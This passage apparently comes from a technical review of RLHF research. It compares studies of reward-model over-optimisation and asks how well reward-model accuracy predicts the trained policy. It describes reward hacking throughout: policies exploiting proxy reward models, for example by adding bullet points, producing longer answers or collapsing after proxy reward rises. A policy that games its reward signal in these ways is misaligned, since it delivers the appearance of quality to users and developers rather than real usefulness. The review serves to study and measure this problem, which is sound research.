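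The human win rates of these six models ranged from 38% to 55%. The result suggests that a simulator can separate good methods from bad ones, but it is little evidence that a simulator can rank methods a point or two apart, as researchers often need to do in a new paper. The ranking also depends on the simulator. With the single GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1,024 came out well ahead of reinforcement learning. Some of the agreement between people and simulated annotators may come from a shared bias toward longer answers. People preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the simulated annotators in 64%, and answers became much longer after training with either kind of label. A method that lengthens answers would therefore do well with both, even if the answers were no more useful.

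The general shape of the gold curve seems to transfer to human judgment too. Scores from human judges rose and then fell as optimisation increased in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, and again in AlpacaFarm, at least with all the methods combined. The human curves are too coarse to show whether they follow the formulas fitted to synthetic data.

The location of the peak deserves much less trust. Reinforcement learning in AlpacaFarm peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps with both human and simulated labels, but the researchers used a KL penalty of 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 in the simulator because the reward models had different scales. They warn that good training settings do not carry over between human labels and the simulator. The peak also depends on label noise. Their best-of-n curve had no peak within the range they tested when 17.5% of labels were flipped, but it had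 one at 25%.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and built a proxy by hand instead of training one. The proxy matched the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. They varied the size of the reversed group from 5% to 20% of the summaries, so they decided in advance where the proxy would start to fail. Such an experiment is a good test of whether a method can find the best n, where the true reward peaks, but it doesn't show where a real reward model fails.

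Results from trained proxies have the same dependence, though it is harder to see, because researchers choose the proxies' size, data and gold model. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation runs, the gold score under Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL distance of around 100 nats. Stiennon and colleagues, working with human ratings on the same kind of Reddit posts, adopted policies only 14 and 18 nats from their starting model. The models and training methods differ too much for a direct comparison, and the adopted policies may not have been exactly at the peak. Still, a developer who used the synthetic experiment's 100 nats as a stopping point would be taking a large risk.

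### Checks on a synthetic experiment

The easiest check is to repeat the experiment with different amounts of label noise. At a minimum, researchers could compare clean labels with labels about as inconsistent as people's, measured by the same held-out comparison that Dubois and colleagues used. Flipping labels uniformly at random is simple but unrealistic, since people disagree most when two answers are close. Researchers could instead sample each label using the gold model's predicted probability, which puts most of the noise on close pairs. Gao and colleagues rejected this option because it gave noisier results. A conclusion that holds only without noise may not hold for human labels.

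Scoring the finished policies with a second gold model takes little computing and shows whether the measured peak depends on which gold model is used. Training new proxies and policies on the second model's labels takes far more, but also shows whether a different source of labels would have produced a different failure. Averaging two gold models, as in one of the 2026 experiments, reduces the influence of each model's quirks, but researchers should also report the two curves separately, because the average can hide a difference in where they peak.

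An evaluator that had no part in the labelling can reveal whether the policy has learned to exploit the gold model. It should come from a different model family, because AlpacaFarm's annotators clustered strongly. Yang and colleagues' definition of hacking is a useful starting point, but it needs a margin for sampling error so that a chance drop of half a point doesn't count as hacking. Even a well-chosen evaluator can share the gold model's and people's preference for longer answers, so researchers should also compare answers of similar length.

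None of these checks involves people, but human comparisons near the apparent peak can test whether people also see the decline that the gold model measures. This doesn't require a full human curve. Researchers could ask people to compare the checkpoint at the synthetic peak with a later one whose gold score is clearly lower. If the decline corresponds to 5 points of win rate, people should prefer the earlier checkpoint about 55% of the time. By the same formula as before, detecting that preference takes about 780 comparisons, which would cost about $235 at AlpacaFarm's prices. Detecting a 2-point decline would take 4,900 comparisons and cost almost $1,500.

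If people prefer the later checkpoint, the synthetic gold reward peaked too early. If they prefer the earlier one, the decline is real, but human preference could have peaked even earlier. A second comparison, with a checkpoint from before the synthetic peak, is therefore worth paying for. A split close to 50–50 could mean that quality has levelled off or that the raters can't see the difference, as when Wen and colleagues' raters approved wrong answers that they had no time to check.

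## How well reward-model accuracy predicts the trained policy

Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, ranked by true quality from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). They form 45 pairs. One reward model ranks them correctly except that it reverses ranks 2 to 4 and ranks 7 to 10, which misorders 3 + 6 = 9 pairs. A second puts the worst answer first and ranks the other nine correctly, which misorders the nine pairs that include the worst answer. Both models have an accuracy of 36/45, or 80%, but best-of-10 picks the best answer with the first model and the worst with the second.

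The table gives the average true rank of the selected answer when n of the ten are drawn at random.

| n | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

With the second reward model, selection helps at n = 2 and then does harm, because the model picks the worst answer whenever it is among the draws. The effect of optimisation depends on which answers a reward model misranks, which accuracy doesn't measure. Under the independent-noise model described earlier, 80% accuracy would mean that about 65% of any proxy gain is real for both reward models.

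Developers still rely on accuracy because they can test a reward model on stored pairs of answers in minutes, before training any policy. Experiments are needed to show how well the result predicts the performance of the trained policy.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this question in a synthetic gold setup in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. (This is not the Wen team that tested hurried raters.) They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 comparisons from public datasets, flipping a different share of the labels for each. The flips were nested, so a training set with 5% of its labels flipped and one with 15% flipped disagreed on 10% of the labels.

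Each reward model then served as gold, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs. This required only ten optimised policies for each method, because the researchers could score a policy optimised against one model with all the others. They measured accuracy as the share of RewardBench answer pairs that the proxy and the gold model ranked in the same order. RewardBench is a widely used accuracy benchmark, and they also optimised the policies on its 2,733 distinct prompts, using best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty.

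To compare results across gold models with different scales, they used what they call the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimised directly against the gold model with the same settings. If optimising against gold raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. Despite the name, a higher value is better. A negative value means that optimising against the proxy lowered the gold reward.

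Accuracy and this ratio had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, was 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.47 for PPO. So the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO. Wen and colleagues describe the relationship as weak, but it would still be useful to a developer with no other information.

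Picking the single best reward model is harder. The researchers took the most accurate of the nine proxies and scored it as one divided by its policy's rank, so first place scores 1 and third place scores 1/3. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for a random choice.

The PPO figures are less reliable than the best-of-n ones. In a later experiment, the researchers varied the KL penalty using the same reward models. At a penalty of zero, they reported a Spearman correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67, but the score for picking the best reward model fell from 0.52 to 0.40 at that penalty, and to 0.38 at a penalty of 0.1, not far above chance. Since two measurements of nominally the same setting differ by 0.13, smaller differences between PPO results in this study deserve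 little weight.

### Which test pairs are most informative

Wen and colleagues found that a test did not consistently predict better when its answers came from the model that the developer was going to train. With pairs written by the policy's starting model, the correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. With RewardBench's original pairs, which came from many models, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.61, respectively.

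The quality of the answers in the test set mattered more. The researchers generated many answers to each prompt, sorted them by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better answer in each pair came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from near the bottom. For PPO, it predicted best when the better answer came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. They attribute this to PPO optimising harder, so that its policy produces more high-ranking answers, which the reward model has to judge correctly. This fits the ten-answer example, where only the mistake at the top of the ranking was disastrous. The finding is difficult to apply because identifying top-ranked answers takes either gold scores or a lot of human ranking.

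How well accuracy predicts the policy's results also depends on the test prompts. With best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the policy's maths results, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. A high overall score may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a specialised use. With PPO, matching the categories did not reliably help, and accuracy on maths prompts barely predicted maths results (a correlation of 0.15). The researchers suggest that PPO mixes the effects of different prompts because it trains one policy on all of them. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the correlation for PPO, but affected best-of-n less.

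The most practical suggestion is to collect more answers for each prompt. With five answers per prompt, which form ten pairs, accuracy correlated at 0.66 with best-of-n results and 0.67 with PPO results, compared with about 0.64 for both with one pair per prompt. That gain is smaller than the variation between randomly drawn test sets. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers to existing prompts was generally better than adding new prompts. But ranking five answers takes more comparisons than ranking two. When the researchers simulated noisy annotators and fixed the number of comparisons, extra answers still helped for best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no clear benefit for PPO.

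Calibration error measures how far a reward model's predicted probabilities are from how often it is right. It had almost no relationship with the results (correlations of 0.17 and 0.06).

### Equal accuracy, different over-optimisation

Wen and colleagues also compared their best-of-n results with the relationship between accuracy and real gain that would hold if the noise were independent and normal. This relationship is equivalent to the arcsine formula given earlier. Many reward models followed the expected trend, but some were clear outliers.

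The gold curves explain why. Gold scores hardly fell as best-of-n selected from more samples when the reward model serving as gold was trained on unflipped labels. When it was trained with 15% of its labels flipped, gold scores fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Independent normal noise never makes gold scores fall, so it can't be the only cause of the second result.

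This also counts against the idea that a reward model's performance on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak support for that idea. Accuracy and validation loss are different measures, but both average over the same kind of ordinary pairs.

All ten reward models started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which was also the starting policy. They differed only in label noise, and the gold model both provided the labels for measuring their accuracy and scored the trained policies. Developers have to compare reward models with different origins, using benchmark labels that reflect someone else's idea of a good answer. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may therefore be higher than a developer would find in practice.

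Some of the researchers' further tests support this suspicion. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results considerably less well for reward models trained on different amounts of data than for Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on the same data. This is probably because the models trained on different amounts of data were all about equally accurate. The researchers also tested public reward models with best-of-32 and had GPT-4o grade the selected answers. Overall, models with higher RewardBench accuracy gave better results, but models with similar accuracy gave noticeably different results.

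### Good at selecting answers, bad at training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with more varied origins. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results very well, with a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score and its average result. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each prompt, drawn from seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. They generated the answers with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They had also tried stronger models, but more of the 16 answers were then correct, so the reward model's choice mattered less. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies when the choice of answer can greatly affect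 the result.

The researchers then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of their reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. Before this training, the average was 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 strong, on-policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 weak, on-policy | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
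| 3 built on Llama Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO results come from different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable. The nine strong on-policy models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by only 1.2 points. The highest PPO result came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on the benchmark, the second lowest of the nine.

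"On-policy" usually means that training data comes from the current policy, but Malik and colleagues use it for a reward model that comes from the same line of models as the policy and was trained on similar prompts. Their first group of "off-policy" reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was fine-tuned from the same base model as the Tulu policy but in a different way. The second group started from Tulu but was trained only on a dataset whose prompts differed from those used in PPO.

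The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's answers, but training Tulu with them barely improved it. The reward model with the top benchmark score was also the best of all 17 at selection, yet the policy trained with it scored 54.5, only 0.4 points above the starting model. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

The selection results show that these reward models can rank the starting policy's answers adequately, so the trouble must arise once training begins to change the policy, or from the way PPO uses the scores. Malik and colleagues do not establish which. As the policy changes, it may produce answers that a Llama-based reward model scores inaccurately. Or the scores may give PPO a poor learning signal, which Razin and colleagues showed can happen even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. A separate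 test found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do, so a mismatched reward model may also give higher scores to a style that the policy does not naturally produce.

These PPO results also give limited information about over-optimisation, because the researchers tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate checkpoint for each reward model. Two reward models could therefore get the same result even if the policy trained on one stayed near its peak and the policy trained on the other collapsed soon after peaking.

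### Earlier signs of the same pattern

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, had already seen PPO results level off. They compared four reward models by using each to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 56.8 on their tests before this training. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on UltraFeedback (a public dataset of AI-labelled comparisons) alone or on a mixture of datasets.

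| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-n gain | PPO average | PPO, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest accuracy gave the lowest PPO average, but the averages differ by only 1.2 points, so repeating the training could easily change their order. Best-of-n gains varied more and, unlike accuracy, separated the large reward models from the small ones. At both sizes, training on UltraFeedback alone gave a slightly better policy than training on the mixture. PPO used UltraFeedback prompts, so this is slim evidence for the later finding that a reward model's training prompts should match the policy's.

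The average also hides differences between skills. School maths scores ranged from 51% to 58%, and the policy that did best at maths did not do best on a test of instruction following. The choice of reward model would therefore have mattered to a developer who cared about one of those skills.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They argue that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped reward-model training at different points to get accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In every task, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

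The evidence that high reward-model accuracy harms the trained policy is weak. The researchers judged the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies were about 70%, 78% and 71%. These judges were hardly more accurate than the best proxies, so a policy that they scored lower was not necessarily worse. Chance could also make a moderately accurate reward model look best. If accuracy made no difference and the researchers compared ten reward models, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in ten. Most of the ten would have intermediate accuracy, so one of those would usually produce the best policy. Showing that high accuracy does harm would take repeated runs at each level of accuracy and a more reliable judge.

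Chen and colleagues suggest that the more accurate reward models caused overfitting, and that the ones that trained the best policies gave rewards better suited to the task. Their measurements don't show a consistent pattern across tasks. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher but less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. Training stopped whenever the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about heavy optimisation.

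### Same scores, one stable run and one collapse

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, provide a more recent example with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. They compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a model specially trained to judge. On three benchmarks, scored as choices between two answers, the two were almost level:

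| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

They then used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with PPO. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the policy also improved steadily on tests of reasoning, coding, instruction following and general conversation. With RRM-32B, the policy's average score on those tests collapsed. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the judges' benchmark scores or the reward curves.

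Lai and colleagues think the difference lies in the reasons behind the verdicts. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare the judges' written reasoning with reference explanations. RRM-32B missed the decisive reason in 59% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For instance, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but do so because it contains bullet points. This doesn't affect the judge's accuracy on stored pairs, but a policy trained against the judge can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues propose replacing plain accuracy with a score based on sound reasons.

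The comparison uses only one run per judge, and the judges differ in more than their reasoning. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, so the kind of mismatch that Malik and colleagues found could have contributed. A judge's written explanation may also not reflect what determined its verdict.

In the same project, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on the correctness of its verdicts alone, which raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 57.6 on their tests, slightly below the 58.1 averaged by the policy trained with the original judge. Across all the judges they used to train policies, accuracy on the three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's results.

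### Why the studies differ

Correlations from 0.87 down to nearly zero look contradictory, but much of the difference comes from which reward models each study compared. A wide range of quality makes prediction easy. If accuracy and results follow a straight line with constant scatter, and r is their correlation over a wide range of models, then their correlation within a narrower group is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

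where k is the spread of accuracy in the narrow group as a fraction of the spread in the wide one. With r = 0.87, halving the spread reduces the correlation to 0.66, and cutting it to a fifth reduces it to 0.33. On HelpSteer3, the judges that Lai and colleagues compared all scored between about 73% and 76%. A correlation of 0.37 among so few judges with such similar scores is compatible with a strong relationship over a wider range, or with none at all.

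The published scores in *RewardBench 2* show the same effect within one study. The benchmark score and the PPO result correlate at 0.88 across all twelve on-policy reward models. Across the nine strong ones, the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The formula would predict about 0.5 for the nine, so a narrower range may not be the whole explanation. PPO results may also level off once a reward model is good enough, at least when researchers report the best checkpoint.

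In both studies that tried best-of-n and PPO on many reward models, accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of the starting model's answers, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. PPO also responds to the size of the scores, and it can move the policy much further from the starting model.

A reward model's accuracy also doesn't carry over to every policy. Adding the five mismatched reward models in *RewardBench 2* to the nine strong ones changes the correlation between accuracy and PPO results to −0.72. The researchers picked those five models to explore the mismatch, so this figure doesn't describe reward models in general. But it is a realistic warning to developers who download the top model on a leaderboard, since that model probably has a different training history from their own policy. Wen and colleagues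 could not have seen this effect in their main experiment because all their reward models came from the policy's starting model.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. Wen and colleagues used the same gold model for accuracy and for the final result, so the two measures shared a standard. The other studies used task benchmarks or different reward models, whose scores may depend on qualities that the accuracy test didn't cover. The results also depend on when researchers measure. If Lai and colleagues had reported only the best checkpoint of each run, their results would not have shown the collapse. Policies trained with reward models of similar accuracy may reach similar peaks but perform very differently afterwards. No study here tests that directly, but it would reconcile the plateau in *RewardBench 2* with the collapse in *R-Align*.

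### A weak predictor is still a predictor

Accuracy is still a good way to reject bad reward models, though it is a poor way to choose among good ones. The three weak reward models in *RewardBench 2*, which the researchers deliberately trained on flipped labels, scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark. Their policies started at 54.1 and ended at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 respectively. The benchmark scores would have been enough to identify all three reward models as poor choices, and the last as harmful, before anyone spent money on training the policies.

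Reward-model accuracy is even weaker as a substitute for tracking the gold reward during training. Developers measure accuracy once, before training, so it cannot show when a particular run has passed its peak gold reward. Even if a test perfectly predicted which reward model would produce the best policy, the developer would still have to decide when to stop training. Several groups have tried to build benchmarks whose scores follow training results more closely, but these have the same limitation.

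Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself, training a new one from their own line of models on prompts like those the policy will see. The results support this advice. Any of the nine strong on-policy reward models would have raised the Tulu policy's average by at least 5.4 points, while the best of the higher-scoring Llama-based models raised it by 2.3.

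## Tests redesigned to predict the trained policy

To find out whether a test of reward models predicts training results, researchers have to train a policy with each reward model and compare the policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations, using votes from real users as the gold measure.

### A test checked against human votes

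The first part of the test uses 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 people voted on answers from 20 language models. The researchers measured each reward model's ordinary accuracy and how well its outputs reproduced the voters' overall ranking of the 20 models.

The second part uses questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. A language model answers each question 32 times, so the researchers can plot best-of-n performance up to n = 32 and record the curve's highest point and its end. If the highest point is above the end, performance peaked and then fell as n grew. This happened with many reward models on coding.

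For the check, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine public reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one, then trained the same Llama model on those pairs with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

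| Reward model | Accuracy, human votes | Accuracy, checkable answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
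| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |

The Arena scores have a margin of error of about 10 points. The starting model scored 1178, so the best policy would beat it in about 55% of votes, and the last four policies were no better than the starting model.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the Arena score, while agreement with the voters' ranking of the 20 models barely predicted it. Skywork 27B ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the voters did (a rank correlation of 0.95) but had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual comparisons. Errors on single answers can cancel out in a ranking of models, but a policy learns from the single answers. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena score.

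Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared more than 70 combinations of metric and subject on the same nine models, so the best combination's result is probably partly due to luck. The result depends heavily on the two Athene models, which four of the researchers helped build. In the table, accuracy on human votes correlates at 0.71 with the Arena score, but at only 0.28 when the Athene models are excluded.

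They also found that a reward model's weakest categories predicted the Arena score better than its average. They put its accuracy in six categories, such as coding and maths, on a common scale and took a low quantile instead of the mean, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They say this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. Nemotron fits this explanation, since it tied for third of nine on instruction following but came eighth on coding, and its policy finished last. OffsetBias does not, because it was among the bottom three in all six categories, yet its policy came fourth. The reward model did, however, rank second on checkable answers.

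Votes from thousands of users are the best gold measure in any of these studies, but most of the training prompts, the test comparisons and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Some of the agreement between the test and the votes may therefore reflect the tastes of that website's users. A simple baseline that favours longer answers scored 59.8% on the human votes, higher than three of the nine real reward models, but only 46% on checkable answers.

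The result may not carry over to PPO. In this form of DPO, the reward models scored only the starting model's answers, never those of a policy that training had already changed. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that their best-of-n measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation. Those measures stop at n = 32, a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats from the starting model, and reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further.

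### How much of the possible gain is lost

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured how each reward model behaves under heavy selection, then looked for a test that predicts that behaviour and needs little compute. They chose maths problems because the correctness of an answer is an undisputed gold reward.

They took 14 public reward models and had each choose among 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. To each curve they fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, and they defined the "degree of overoptimization" as

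γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx

Here x is the square root of the KL distance, and both integrals run from 0 to the largest value reached, about 2.4. The function f is the gold gain when the gold measure picks the answers, and g is the gold gain when the reward model picks them. The value of γ is 0 for a reward model that selects as well as the gold measure and 1 for one that does no better than random selection.

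The second case shows that the name is misleading, because γ measures the share of the possible gain that a reward model loses for any reason. Random picking has no peak and no decline, yet it gets a worse γ than most reward models that do decline. In an invented example, let f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x). One reward model has g(x) = x(0.8 − 0.3x), so its gold gain rises to 0.53 at about n = 15 and falls to 0.17 by n = 1,024. Another has g(x) = 0.313x, and its gain rises steadily to 0.76. Both have a γ of about 0.63, although a developer has reason to stop early only with the first.

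Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, so Kim and colleagues tried 16 test designs that need less computation. Each checks whether the reward model scores correct answers above incorrect ones. The table gives the r² between the test score and γ for seven of the designs, with a maths-trained Mistral model as the policy.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
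| 1, written by a person | 1, GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 styles of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | 0.82 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, from random models | 0.92 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models (all must rank lower) | 0.94 |
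| 3, from random models | 3, from random models (average over pairs) | 0.89 |

The first design is the one RewardBench uses for maths. It fails because the human and machine-written solutions differ in obvious ways unrelated to correctness. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407. A small OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on this design, but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions at greater length. Of the 14 reward models, it was the worst at choosing answers in practice.

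Answers from many different models help because they contain many kinds of mistake, whereas restyled versions of one answer repeat the same mistake. More answers per prompt also helped, far more than it did in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

The design that tracked γ most closely was not the best predictor of PPO results. It counts a problem as passed only if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and its r² was 0.94 with γ but 0.74 with the accuracy of the PPO-trained policies. Averaging over the nine pairs instead gave an r² of 0.89 with γ and 0.83 with PPO accuracy. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law in benchmark design. They measured γ with best-of-n, which depends on the top of the ranking, so a test tuned to γ becomes a test of strict ranking. They argue that PPO depends more on a steady signal across many answers.

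The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a real decline is weak. They ran PPO with only ten of the reward models, and the resulting policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of 500 problems, a range of about two standard errors. They repeated the experiment with a Llama policy and nine reward models. Their published scores give the two designs an r² of 0.78 and 0.82 with the Llama PPO results, so the gap is only about half as large.

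Part of the validation is also circular. Kim and colleagues found that γ strongly predicts best-of-64 accuracy, but both measures come from the same reward models choosing among the same policy's answers to the same problems. The PPO runs and a second set of problems, from the Chinese college entrance exam, are better checks. Outside maths, Kim and colleagues compared nine reward models using best-of-16. Their design predicted coding results better than existing benchmarks did. On safety, where GPT-4o-mini served as the gold reward, the linear relationship was not significant, though the rank correlation exceeded 0.6.

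### The quality of the top-ranked answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, propose a measure that can be calculated for any reward model once somebody has graded a stock of answers. (They are not the Chen team behind the "accuracy paradox".) For a chosen fraction η, such as a quarter, it is

RETA(η) = average quality of the top fraction η by reward-model score / average quality of all answers

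with the ratio averaged over prompts. Suppose eight answers to a prompt have qualities 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5. If the reward model's top two have qualities 7 and 5, RETA(¼) is 6/5 = 1.2. Perfect selection would give 1.3, and random selection would give 1 on average.

Their stock contains 256 answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 100 prompts. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 10 for about $199 in total, and testing a new reward model requires no further grading. Selecting answers by GPT-4's own grades gives a RETA(¼) of 1.184. The ten reward models they tested scored between 1.032 and 1.063, so the best achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

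They average over many top answers because a single answer is too noisy. One of their own models ranked ninth of ten on a common measure based on each reward model's first choice, but second when they used each model's second choice instead.

The averaging can hide over-optimisation, which begins at the very top of the ranking. In the earlier ten-answer example, the second reward model puts the worst answer first. A test on the top half would still pass it, because its top five answers have an average true rank of 4, close to the first model's 3 and better than the 5.5 expected by chance.

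Keeping the top fraction η of answers moves the policy by log(1/η) nats, so smaller fractions are a better test for over-optimisation. RETA(¼) corresponds to only 1.4 nats, and a fraction of 1/64 to 4.2. Chen and colleagues therefore also plot RETA against η. For three of the ten reward models, quality began to fall as η approached zero. A developer who uses one of these three models only to select answers can read the best cut-off from the curve, although the estimates get noisier as η shrinks.

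The reward model RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy of the ten on the standard test data, 83.3%, but came ninth on RETA(¼). Chen and colleagues suspect that the test data had leaked into its training. However, ordinary accuracy would also have exposed the problem if measured on fresh answers. RAFT-3B scored 42.8% on pairs drawn from the same 256 answers, and across the ten reward models this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with RETA(¼). Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from using fresh, relevant answers, and less of it from the new formula.

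Chen and colleagues validated RETA against how often GPT-4 preferred the top 64 of 256 answers to its own. This is nearly the same measurement as RETA, with the same judge. They used no trained policy in the validation and leave the link with RLHF results to future work.

### Six reward models and a surprise at the bottom

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters confirmed that both answers were generally good. In the main test, the reward models did not see the user's history, and the best model reached 75.9% in its strongest subject area.

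To check whether the benchmark predicts training results, the researchers used six reward models to select among 16 answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy and to train that policy using PPO with no KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the results against each user's criteria from 0 to 1. The starting policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
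|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation with the benchmark is 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model that came last on the benchmark, where it scored barely above chance, produced the second-best result with both methods.

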